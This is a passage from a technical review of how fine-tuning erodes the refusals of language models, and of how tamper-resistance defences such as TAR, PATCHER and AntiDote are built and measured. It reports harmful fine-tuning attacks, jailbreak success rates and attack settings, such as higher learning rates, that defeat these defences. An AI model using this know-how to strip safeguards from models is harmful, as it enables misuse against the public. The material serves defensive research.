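Fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered general ability by almost 14 points, a large loss, though the paper describes it as comparatively limited. After 5,000 examples, the model did little better than guessing. A user who checked general ability would probably have rejected both fully fine-tuned models, so these runs show what badly chosen settings can do rather than what careful users should expect. The LoRA runs also had their own learning rate and batch size, so comparing them with full fine-tuning doesn't fully isolate the effect of LoRA.

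This LoRA result may differ from that of Li and colleagues partly because of the number of passes through the data. Li and colleagues made a single pass through the same number of Alpaca examples and saw no loss of refusals. They also used different models and harmful requests, so the difference may have other causes.

Two maths experiments on Llama 2 also suggest that a model can learn more without losing more safety. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised accuracy from 18.4% to 21.0% and the harmful score from zero to 41.0%. In a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and the harmful score only from 1.5% to 3.3%. The model that learned more maths lost far less safety, though the two groups used different harmful requests and judges.

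Good fine-tuning settings don't guarantee that a model stays safe. Llama 2 became less safe in 2023 under the officially recommended settings, and LoRA doesn't protect every model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports that LoRA training on GSM8K left the average harmfulness rating of Llama 3.2 3B at 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised that of Qwen3 1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63, slightly more than full fine-tuning did.

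### How curvature could bend training towards unsafe changes

It is still puzzling that maths or summaries should affect refusals at all. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a mathematical account. It measures alignment by the average log-probability that the model gives to approved answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. For a small parameter change δ, the loss of alignment is about

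Δu ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction alters the probabilities of the model's answers. If a few directions have much larger values than the rest, they form the sensitive subspace, and changes within it cause nearly all the damage.

Changing a model's weights in a random direction would almost never do much harm to its safeguards. If d directions among n parameters are sensitive, then on average a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length lies in the sensitive subspace. For ten directions among a billion parameters, that is one part in a hundred million. Since fine-tuning often damages safety, the paper argues that fine-tuning updates can't be random in this sense.

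The next assumption is initial orthogonality: at the start of training, the gradient of the harmless task, g, lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace. Methods that remove conflicting parts of the gradient try to bring about exactly this situation. But the gradient changes as the parameters move. After a short training time t, the total movement is about

δ(t) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) Hg,

where H contains the second derivatives of the task loss, which describe its curvature. The first term avoids the sensitive subspace, but the second may not. Curvature coupling is the assumption that Hg does have a part in that subspace, with a size of at least γ when weighted by the Fisher matrix. The weighted drift is then at least about γt²/2, and because alignment loss depends on its square,

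Δu is at least about ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

An invented example shows how this happens. Let u be a parameter that the task uses and s one that refusals depend on, both starting at zero. Let the task loss be −u + 0.1us. At the start, the gradient is −1 for u and 0 for s, so training moves only u. As u grows, the gradient for s, which is about 0.1u, becomes positive and s falls. It reaches about −0.05 at training time t = 1 and −0.2 at t = 2. If the alignment loss is 50s², it rises from about 0.125 to 2 between those times.

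Early in training, the loss grows with the fourth power of training time t, so doubling t multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient had pointed into the sensitive subspace from the start, drift would grow in proportion to t, and doubling t would only quadruple the loss. In plain gradient descent with small steps, t is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, so doubling the learning rate should have the same effect as training for twice as long. This fits the evidence that aggressive settings do more damage.

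The result depends on strong assumptions. The main version assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned (an appendix relaxes this), that losses are smooth, and that steps are very small. It applies only early in training. The paper calls the damage inevitable only for tasks that meet its conditions, and it assumes curvature coupling without showing that common tasks have it. As written, the proof also doesn't establish fourth-power growth for the very start of training, because it subtracts an error term of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small (at t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001).

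The experiments tested other parts of the theory. In the two small models, a few directions dominated the Fisher matrix, as the theory predicts. An overlap score, calculated from F and the change in the weights, mostly separated more harmful datasets from less harmful ones after full fine-tuning, but not clearly after LoRA. Some datasets in the more harmful group consisted of bad medical or risky financial advice, which few honest users would choose. The fourth-power law remains untested because the researchers measured neither the growth of alignment loss over time nor the strength of curvature coupling, which they considered to require too much computation.

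### Late layers and surviving refusal signals

A model processes text through a series of layers, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* locates the main change in the last ones. On this account, the fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but those layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

Some of the evidence comes from Fisher information again. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sensitivity of refusals to changes in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold. The corresponding figure for science questions was 1.2. If sensitivity can change this much during training, the main version of the curvature theory, which keeps F fixed at its starting value, may be a poor approximation. (An appendix to that theory allows for gradual change.)

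The researchers also decoded the model's intermediate states into words, layer by layer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words appeared earlier and became stronger.

In another experiment, the researchers copied the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The result is weak evidence about where in the model the damage occurred, because the next token's probabilities are calculated directly from that state. Copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

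Refusals return easily, which is better evidence that the model retains something useful. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the harmful score of one fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no further training. For another, which had received much less refusal training beforehand, the score fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that a model's internal recognition of harm remains readable far into an answer, if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

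This account fits well with the importance of the first few tokens, since the last layers determine how an answer begins. Together, the two ideas suggest that accidental fine-tuning damage is mostly a change in how the model responds to harmful requests, and that it can be repaired with little effort.

### Precautions for honest users

Cleaning the data matters most for someone like the retailer with unfiltered chat logs. When Li and colleagues added 250 openly harmful question-and-answer pairs to a set of 5,000 training examples, refusals fell to 4% in Llama and 6% in Qwen. SaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that keeps updates away from directions associated with safety, raised them only to 16% and 12%. With clean data, plain LoRA kept refusals at 95% and 99%, so SaLoRA had little to improve.

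A user with clean data can start with LoRA, a moderate learning rate and few passes over the data, then check whether the model still refuses harmful requests and retains its general ability. These choices require no extra resources to try, although LoRA may learn less from a large dataset.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helps, but by varying amounts. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, its harmful score was 31.8% without safety examples and 21.8% with 250 harmful requests paired with safe answers. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the score before fine-tuning. They didn't measure the effect on usefulness. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work in which a few safety examples improved safety without making the model less useful.

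Adding safety examples after the main training may work better. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples brought the harmful score back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. In four Llama models repaired after the larger runs, scores on three general tests mostly changed by less than four points, but one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The paper doesn't report whether the repair affected performance on the user's own task.

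Limiting drift in the opening tokens has a better-documented effect on usefulness. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, it reduced Llama 2's summary score from 51.7 to 50.1 and its database-query score from 99.1 to 98.5, which are small losses compared with the large reduction in harm. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the gain from training, while the harmful score, already low at 3.3%, fell to 2.0%. Gemma, which needed little protection, lost almost nothing on any of the three tasks.

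Choosing training examples that are less similar to harmful data can also reduce the accuracy gained from training. When He and colleagues used the 100 GSM8K problems least similar to harmful data, the harmful score was 19.4% instead of 41.0%, and accuracy was 19.2% instead of 21.0%. They call the accuracies similar, but 21.0% was only 2.6 points higher than before training, and the safer selection raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

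Users who add a safety term to the training loss usually control only its average across requests, which can hide serious failures. If a model becomes slightly safer on 95 harmful requests but starts complying with five others, the average may still improve. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often safety gets worse, and reports fewer regressions and better task performance than standard methods.

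The prompt template, the fixed text around each message, can also affect safety. Lyu and colleagues (2024), whom He and colleagues cite, say it plays a crucial role in keeping models aligned after fine-tuning. Even before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful score in the 2023 experiments ranged from zero to 5.5% depending on the prompt. A user should therefore test the original and fine-tuned models with the same template, preferably the one customers will use.

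## How usefulness and resistance are measured

A user who fine-tunes a model on harmless data mainly needs to know whether it still refuses the requests it refused before. A publisher who claims that a model resists malicious fine-tuning must also show that the model is useful, because a useless model would resist misuse too. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets out four conditions for a successful defence: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

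### The four conditions

Resistance concerns harmful training. Let f measure how harmful a model's answers are, let φ be the highest value the publisher will accept, and let M*ₜ be the defended model after t steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means that

f(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t,

so no amount of training makes the model unacceptably harmful. Weak resistance means only that an attacker needs many steps to get past φ, preferably more than they can afford. A defence that holds for 2,000 steps stops an attacker who can pay for 500, but not one who can pay for 5,000.

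The paper suggests setting the threshold φ at the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. A looser standard would require only that the defended model be less harmful than an undefended one after an attack. The paper accepts this as a first research goal on difficult datasets, but not as a real defence.

Stability concerns the defended model as published, before anyone trains it further. If g measures ability on a set of ordinary tasks D_ref, and M₀ and M*₀ are the original and defended models, then

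g(M*₀, D_ref) ≈ g(M₀, D_ref).

The defended model should also be no more biased than the original and no easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick with a prompt into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Generalization means that resistance holds against harmful examples the publisher didn't use to build the defence. In the easier version, the defence and the attack use different examples of the same kind of harm. In the harder version, the kinds of harm differ too. For example, a publisher might build the defence with toxic text and then test it against training on answers to criminal questions. The paper leaves open how much generalization is realistic to expect.

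Trainability concerns harmless fine-tuning. On a harmless task D_ok, the defended model after t₁ steps should do about as well as the undefended model after t₂ steps:

g(M*ₜ₁, D_ok) ≈ g(Mₜ₂, D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε limits how much extra training the defence may cost an honest user.

The paper treats trainability as optional, although it warns that honest users would try to undo a defence that blocked harmless training. Any method they published for doing so would also work for malicious users. A lack of trainability could therefore weaken resistance over time, and tests done before release would not detect this.

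### Two kinds of usefulness

A defended model can be stable, meaning it keeps its existing abilities, without being trainable on new harmless tasks. In a small demonstration, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. After 75 steps of harmful training, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's. The defended model still predicted ordinary English text about as well as the original, but it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data.

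The harm rating stayed low because the model had broken down, not because it kept refusing. By the fiftieth step of the attack, its answers were strings of unconnected words, which a judge has no reason to rate as harmful. At a higher learning rate, the defence failed.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more extreme case, SpecDef, a method that changes a model's weights so that the model answers almost as before but collapses under ordinary training. Scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so a chemist could use the model as downloaded but not adapt it.

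Measuring usefulness only after fine-tuning can also miss damage that a defence does to the model beforehand. The paper on T-Vaccine, another defence, measured usefulness by accuracy after harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues applied T-Vaccine to two Llama 3 models and tested them before any further training. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was below 10%, compared with around 40% without the defence. This might not matter to a company that planned to fine-tune such a model, but it would make the model useless to most people, who use models without training them further.

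### Measuring usefulness

Stability is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can run the same general benchmarks on the original and defended models. However, multiple-choice tests miss some damage. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards made answers to trivia questions worse, which such tests did not detect.

Benchmark scores can also fall because a model fails to follow instructions, even if it hasn't lost knowledge. One published Llama 3 model defended with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro. In 22% of its answers, the model didn't give the letter the question asked for. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers instead of a program that looks for a letter, the score rose to 24%. Other defended versions of the same model scored at least 40%, so the answer format didn't cause most of the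 loss.

A benchmark without sensitive questions can miss excessive refusal, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) therefore reports both the share of safe requests that its defence lets through and the success rate of harmful requests before and after an attack.

Trainability takes more work to measure because it requires fine-tuning both the defended and undefended models. The original model should do badly at the chosen task, so that there is an improvement to compare. In an experiment described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy on school maths from 25.5% to 41.7%. If a defended model started at the same point and reached 33.6%, it would have made only half the improvement, even though its final accuracy would be 81% of the undefended model's.

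Reporting both a model's accuracy and the training steps needed to reach it measures usefulness better than final accuracy alone. If the undefended model needs 200 steps to learn a task and the defended one needs 800, a test that stops at 200 steps will make the defence look very harmful to usefulness, while one that runs to 800 may show no loss of accuracy. Results also depend on the task. Good results on maths are weak evidence that a toxicologist can still train the model, because toxicology data are much closer to what the defence is meant to block.

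### Measuring harm

The harmful score is easy to understand, but it does not distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one if the judge marks both as harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a misleading success rate. Earlier researchers had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

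Their own measure, StrongREJECT, also takes the quality of the answer into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

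Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. The table gives the average difference between judge and human scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a plus sign means the judge overstated harm. The last column gives the average difference regardless of direction.

| Judge | Average difference | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
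| GPT-4 with the 2023 prompt of Qi and colleagues | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The second row covers the judge used for the 2023 results on accidental damage. Those results counted an answer as harmful only if it received the top rating, which probably limits how much they overstate harm.

StrongREJECT's average error is small largely because it includes answers that were plainly harmless. On answers that people rated above zero, the average error was 0.20. Most answers after a successful fine-tuning attack would be rated above zero, so differences of a few hundredths between attacked models mean little. Under the instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must also choose the higher rating when in doubt.

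StrongREJECT comes in two versions, one with a large general model as judge and one with a small model trained to imitate it. Hossain and colleagues used both on the same attacked Llama 3 model without added defences. The average harm score was 0.85 with the large judge and 0.76 with the small one, so comparing papers that used different versions can be misleading.

Souly and colleagues chose 313 questions that someone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Answers to such questions are easy to grade and safe to publish, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help with something difficult, such as developing a weapon.

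WMDP accuracy comes closer to measuring that kind of knowledge, but it does not measure a model's willingness or ability to use it. It is suited to evaluating defences that remove knowledge, while the harmful score and StrongREJECT are suited to evaluating defences that preserve refusals.

### Willing but incompetent

An attack that makes a model more willing to help can also make it less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to MMLU questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse, and the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce its accuracy the most.

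Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues chose the attack settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, regardless of their effect on abilities, Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. The StrongREJECT judge still gave the model a high harm score, because an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct.

A low harm score can also mean that a model is weak rather than safe. After malicious fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10%), so the smaller model scored lower because it gave worse answers.

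### Attack budgets and training settings

Weak resistance is only meaningful relative to an attack budget. A low harmful score after 100 fine-tuning steps shows that the model withstands 100 steps with those settings, but it may not withstand more steps or different settings.

The learning rate can change the result completely. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks it considered. Rosati and colleagues later tested TAR and other defences at five learning rates, counting the steps until a Llama 3.1 model exceeded 60% on the biology part of WMDP. RMU, in the table, removes knowledge by disrupting how a model represents dangerous topics.

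| Defence | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | not within 510 | 40 | 23 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 |

TAR looks excellent at the lowest rate, where accuracy had risen only from 29% to 31% when the run ended. At five times that rate, the knowledge came back in 126 steps. TAR still slowed the attack by a factor of four to seven compared with no defence, but 66 steps is a very short training run.

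A sweep repeats the attack with many settings. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends covering learning rates from one too low for the model to learn anything up to one so high that training ruins the model. The defender can then be reasonably sure that the most damaging rate lies in between. The paper also recommends trying attacks designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

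Scores also vary with the random seed, which fixes details such as the order of the training examples. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) repeated two attacks with three seeds each. In one of them, a defence called RepNoise had harmful scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 (lower is better), and another defence, BECON, had 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. A test with only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise higher, but BECON did better with the other two.

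In the second attack, the averages were almost the same, 32.7 for RepNoise and 33.4 for BECON. But an attacker could try three seeds and keep the most harmful model, which would score 46.2 against RepNoise and 34.3 against BECON. The worst seed is therefore a better measure of a defence than the average when attackers can try again.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, measured harm and general ability at 21 points during each attack, at three learning rates, and ran the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. The resulting graphs, which they call cost curves, make it possible to apply a rule from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems: if doubling the length of an attack makes it more successful, the original attack was too short to prove anything. In all 72 runs on defended models, harm was higher at the end than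 at release.

Measuring harm only at the end of a run would have missed part of the danger. In one run on a defended Qwen3 model, harm peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while general ability dropped from 0.46 to 0.26, close to chance on four-option questions, so an attacker would have stopped earlier. The curves may also overstate how many steps an attack needs, because the learning rate was still rising at the first measurements and a schedule designed for a short run might need fewer.

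### Utility bounds

An attack can make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it unable to answer them competently, so a utility bound excludes attacks that reduce the model's ability too much. Hossain and colleagues allow a drop of at most 10% from the model's score before the attack. In an invented example, a model that scores 0.45 on a benchmark before the attack would have a cut-off of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

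| Attack run | Harm | Benchmark score | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | no |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.42 | yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | yes |

The reported worst case is 0.85. Without the bound it would be 0.95, from a model that has lost more than half its score. With a stricter limit of 5%, the cut-off would be 0.4275 and the reported figure would drop to 0.60, even though the model and the attacks were the same.

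Sampling error can also change whether a run stays within the permitted drop in score. Hossain and colleagues use 560 questions, so a score of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.02, nearly half the permitted drop of 0.045.

A percentage limit also depends on the starting score. If a defence has already reduced a model's score from 0.45 to 0.18, the 10% limit allows attacked models to score as low as 0.162. Few people would want the defended model even before an attack, so the resistance figure should be reported with the stability figure.

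The bound assumes that the benchmark tests abilities the attacker needs. Hossain and colleagues defend their choice by noting that when MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of coding, maths, conversation and following instructions usually did too. This supports excluding the runs that fail the bound, but it doesn't show that the runs that pass have kept those other abilities. Some of the excluded models may also be good enough for a fraudster who wants phishing emails, which need fluent writing but not correct answers to hard exam questions.

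### Adding up a whole training run

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine safety and ability over an entire attack in one number, the tamper resistance integral. At each step t they calculate

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t),

where safety is one minus accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, and capability is average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The integral is the area under this curve from the start of the attack to its last step, T:

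TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

In practice they measure every 100 steps for 500 steps and estimate the area from those points. The published values are all below 1, so they must be areas divided by the length of the run, which is in effect an average.

The integral is higher when a model's safety lasts longer during fine-tuning. For example, suppose two hypothetical models have a constant capability of 0.6 and safety that drops suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3, so that the product of the two scores falls from 0.42 to 0.18. If the drop comes at step 50 in one model and step 400 in the other, their average products over 500 steps are 0.20 and 0.37, although a test at step 500 alone would give both models the same score.

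Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each step and then integrate, because both need to be high at the same time. A model that is perfectly safe but useless in the first half of a run, and perfectly capable but unsafe in the second, would average 0.5 on each measure, and the product of those averages is 0.25. But the product at each step is zero, so the integral is zero.

These scores need careful interpretation because a model that guesses on WMDP's four-option questions has a safety of about 0.75. TAR, which finished last of eleven models, had an average safety of 0.917, meaning it answered about 8% of questions correctly, and an average capability of 0.144. Both accuracies are well below guessing, so the model probably failed to give answers in the expected form.

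Small differences in score aren't informative. A Llama 3 model defended by latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Changing only the batch size of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models.

The integral measures capability during a harmful attack, so a model that collapses under attack gets a low score. Rosati and colleagues instead count such a collapse as a success for the defence, because the attacker ends up with nothing useful. That would be the better view if attackers were the only people who trained models on harmful data, but the retailer whose chat logs contain some abusive messages could lose a working assistant in the same way.

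### Resistance against trainability

A graph can show resistance and trainability as separate values. In the invented example below, trainability is the share of the normal improvement that a defended model still makes on a harmless task. Resistance is one minus the worst harm within the utility bound.

| Defence | Trainability | Resistance | Product | Product with resistance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
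| A | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

On a plot with trainability on the horizontal axis and resistance on the vertical axis, C lies below and to the left of B. B is therefore better on both, and there is no reason to choose C. A, B and D form the frontier, the set of defences that no other defence beats on both measures. Moving along the frontier from A to D increases resistance but reduces trainability.

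Such a frontier applies to only one attack budget. A larger budget can only reduce resistance or leave it unchanged, and D might become less resistant than B if its protection wears off after a few hundred more steps. A publisher could draw one frontier for a budget of a few dollars and another for a few thousand. To account for stability, the graph needs a third axis or a minimum stability score that every defence on it must meet.

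The graph doesn't determine which point on the frontier to choose. A single score does, but only after someone decides how much weight to give usefulness and resistance. Multiplying the two measures puts B first, while squaring resistance, which the optional exponents in Dahlgren and Muhamed's formula allow, puts D first. Either weighting can be reasonable, depending on the model. Giving up four-fifths of what users could gain from fine-tuning would be hard to justify for a small model with little dangerous knowledge, but it might be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

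## Training models to withstand or break down under harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have tried two ways of shifting a model's trade-off between usefulness and resistance to misuse. They train the model against simulated harmful fine-tuning, or they prepare it so that harmful fine-tuning makes it useless to the attacker. In practice the two overlap, because a model that resists an attack often does so by breaking down.

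### How TAR simulates an attack

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the simulation method that later researchers usually compare theirs with. As *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes it, the developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this means pushing the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors while keeping its predictions of ordinary text accurate. Fine-tuning can easily undo this safeguard, so TAR adds a second phase that repeats four steps:

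1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Calculate a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy. This loss is low if the attack has failed.
3. Calculate a retain loss on the original model. This loss is low if general ability is intact.
4. Change θ to lower both losses, and discard the attacked copy.

The whole objective is to

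minimise over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where E averages over different simulated attacks and the two λs set the relative importance of resistance and general ability.

Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how every step of the attack depends on θ, which is impractical with billions of parameters. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each parameter. It also reduces computation by treating intermediate points of one attack as shorter attacks.

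The researchers had more success with a tamper-resistance loss that maximises entropy than with the more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With the reversed loss, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly came back down. With the entropy loss, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in one 1,000-step attack, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in 1,100 at most.

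The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ; x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖².

The first is the usual prediction loss on ordinary text x. The second penalises changes in the model's activations h on that text relative to θ₀, the model before this phase.

### What TAR achieved

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with biology as the forbidden subject. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, excluding biology-related subjects. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, which run for 500 steps by default.

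| Defence | General ability | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the attacks recovered little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR lowered general ability by 12.6 points, or by 10.6 on average across separate versions for biology, chemistry and computer security. In the biology version, the initial safeguard alone reduced general ability to 59.7%, so training against simulated attacks accounts for only the last five points of the drop.

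TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The protection also depends on which attacks the developer simulates. When the researchers left out one type of attack, that attack raised WMDP accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of it to the simulations lowered accuracy to 29.7%, even though the real attacks ran for 500 steps. Beyond 500 steps, the results also varied with the order of the training examples.

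### The economics test

The researchers fine-tuned the biology version of TAR on economics texts to check whether honest users could still train a TAR model. Its accuracy on the high-school economics questions in MMLU rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. In the chemistry version, economics accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.8% and WMDP accuracy fell from 28.4% to 27.5%.

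A TAR model can therefore learn something harmless without regaining much dangerous knowledge. But the researchers didn't fine-tune an undefended model on the same texts, so the test can't show how much TAR reduced trainability. Ordinary Llama 3 might also have gained five points, or it might have gained fifteen. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model recovering economics it knew before the defence damaged its general ability.

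The economics run also used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the 1,000-step attack, so the small rise in WMDP accuracy is weak evidence about what happens when an honest user trains harder.

When TAR keeps WMDP accuracy low after an attack, the model's general ability is also low. In an appendix to the paper, the researchers say they consider this acceptable because preserving ability is then the attacker's problem. They also warn that honest users must keep forbidden material out of their own data, or their models may perform poorly.

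### PATCHER: longer attacks at lower cost

TAR runs a new simulated attack for every change to the model, so long attacks quickly become expensive. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), runs one long attack and reuses the result. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, which the paper calls the attack vector. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on safe answers to harmful requests, using the loss

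L_def(θ) = α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ).

The first term is low if the model still gives safe answers after the attack vector has shifted its weights, and the second is low if it gives safe answers as released. The main experiments use α = 0.5 and repeat the cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 attack steps. Simulating a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

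A made-up model with one parameter illustrates the effect of α. Its loss is θ²/2, which is lowest at zero, and the attack always adds δ = 2. L_def is then lowest at θ = −2α. With α = 0.5, the released model sits at −1 and the attacked one at 1, so they perform equally well. With α = 1, the released model sits at −2 and the attacked one at 0, so only the attacked model works well. In the real experiments, the two losses were similarly almost equal at α = 0.5, while larger values favoured the attacked weights, and α = 1 sometimes made the released model incoherent. But a real model has billions of parameters, so training can also find weights at which adding the attack vector has little effect.

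The paper also offers a theoretical reason for simulating long attacks. PATCHER's gradient only approximates the ideal one, and for a small learning rate η the relative error is at most about

η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)].

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and the real attack, with T_train no longer than T_test. M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the harmful and safe gradients can change, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second part of the bound. The first part grows with the length of the real attack whatever the developer does, so the bound gives little assurance against an attacker who fine-tunes for much longer than the simulated attack.

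Reusing the attack vector for k steps adds only about η²M₋M₊Tk to the bound, where T is the length of the attack. In practice, reusing it for 500 steps instead of 200 made little difference, but at 1,000 steps the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 11.0% to 18.2%.

The main test applied 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning to Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model, using 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The table compares its attack success rate on AdvBench afterwards with that of a model that had received ordinary safety training.

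| Source of the harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| A different safety research dataset | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| A dataset of toxic preference examples | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER was effective when the attack resembled the simulated one but hardly helped with the third dataset. On the larger Llama 3 8B, it reduced the attack's success rate with the familiar dataset from 90.7% to 56.4%. Raising the attacker's learning rate fivefold increased the attack's average success rate against the small model on three benchmarks from about 21% to 64%, not far below the 80% for ordinary safety training. When the attacker first trained the model to prefer harmful answers over refusals, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training.

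The PATCHER model appeared more useful than the model with ordinary safety training after fine-tuning on everyday instructions, scoring 41.9% on MMLU compared with 35.7%. After fine-tuning on programming data, they scored 29.8% and 26.0%, both close to the level of random guessing.

On school maths, the PATCHER model scored 29.6% after full fine-tuning but only 16.6% or 20.0% after LoRA, depending on the rank. The researchers suspect that a model trained to be insensitive to changes in its weights may be hard to improve with low-rank updates. However, the model with ordinary safety training also scored only 16.0% after LoRA, so PATCHER is probably not the cause.

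All these usefulness figures come from training data that still contained harmful examples, so they are more informative about the retailer with some abusive messages in its chat logs than about a chemist with clean data.

### AntiDote: a network that generates attacks

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaces the simulated training run with a second neural network. This adversary network takes the language model's internal activations on a harmful request and produces a LoRA add-on intended to make the model comply. Generating an add-on this way is much faster than fine-tuning one.

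The adversary and the model take turns. First the adversary trains to produce more damaging add-ons, and then the model trains to stay safe with an add-on in place. For a harmful request x with a safe answer yₛ and a harmful one yₕ, the model's safety loss is

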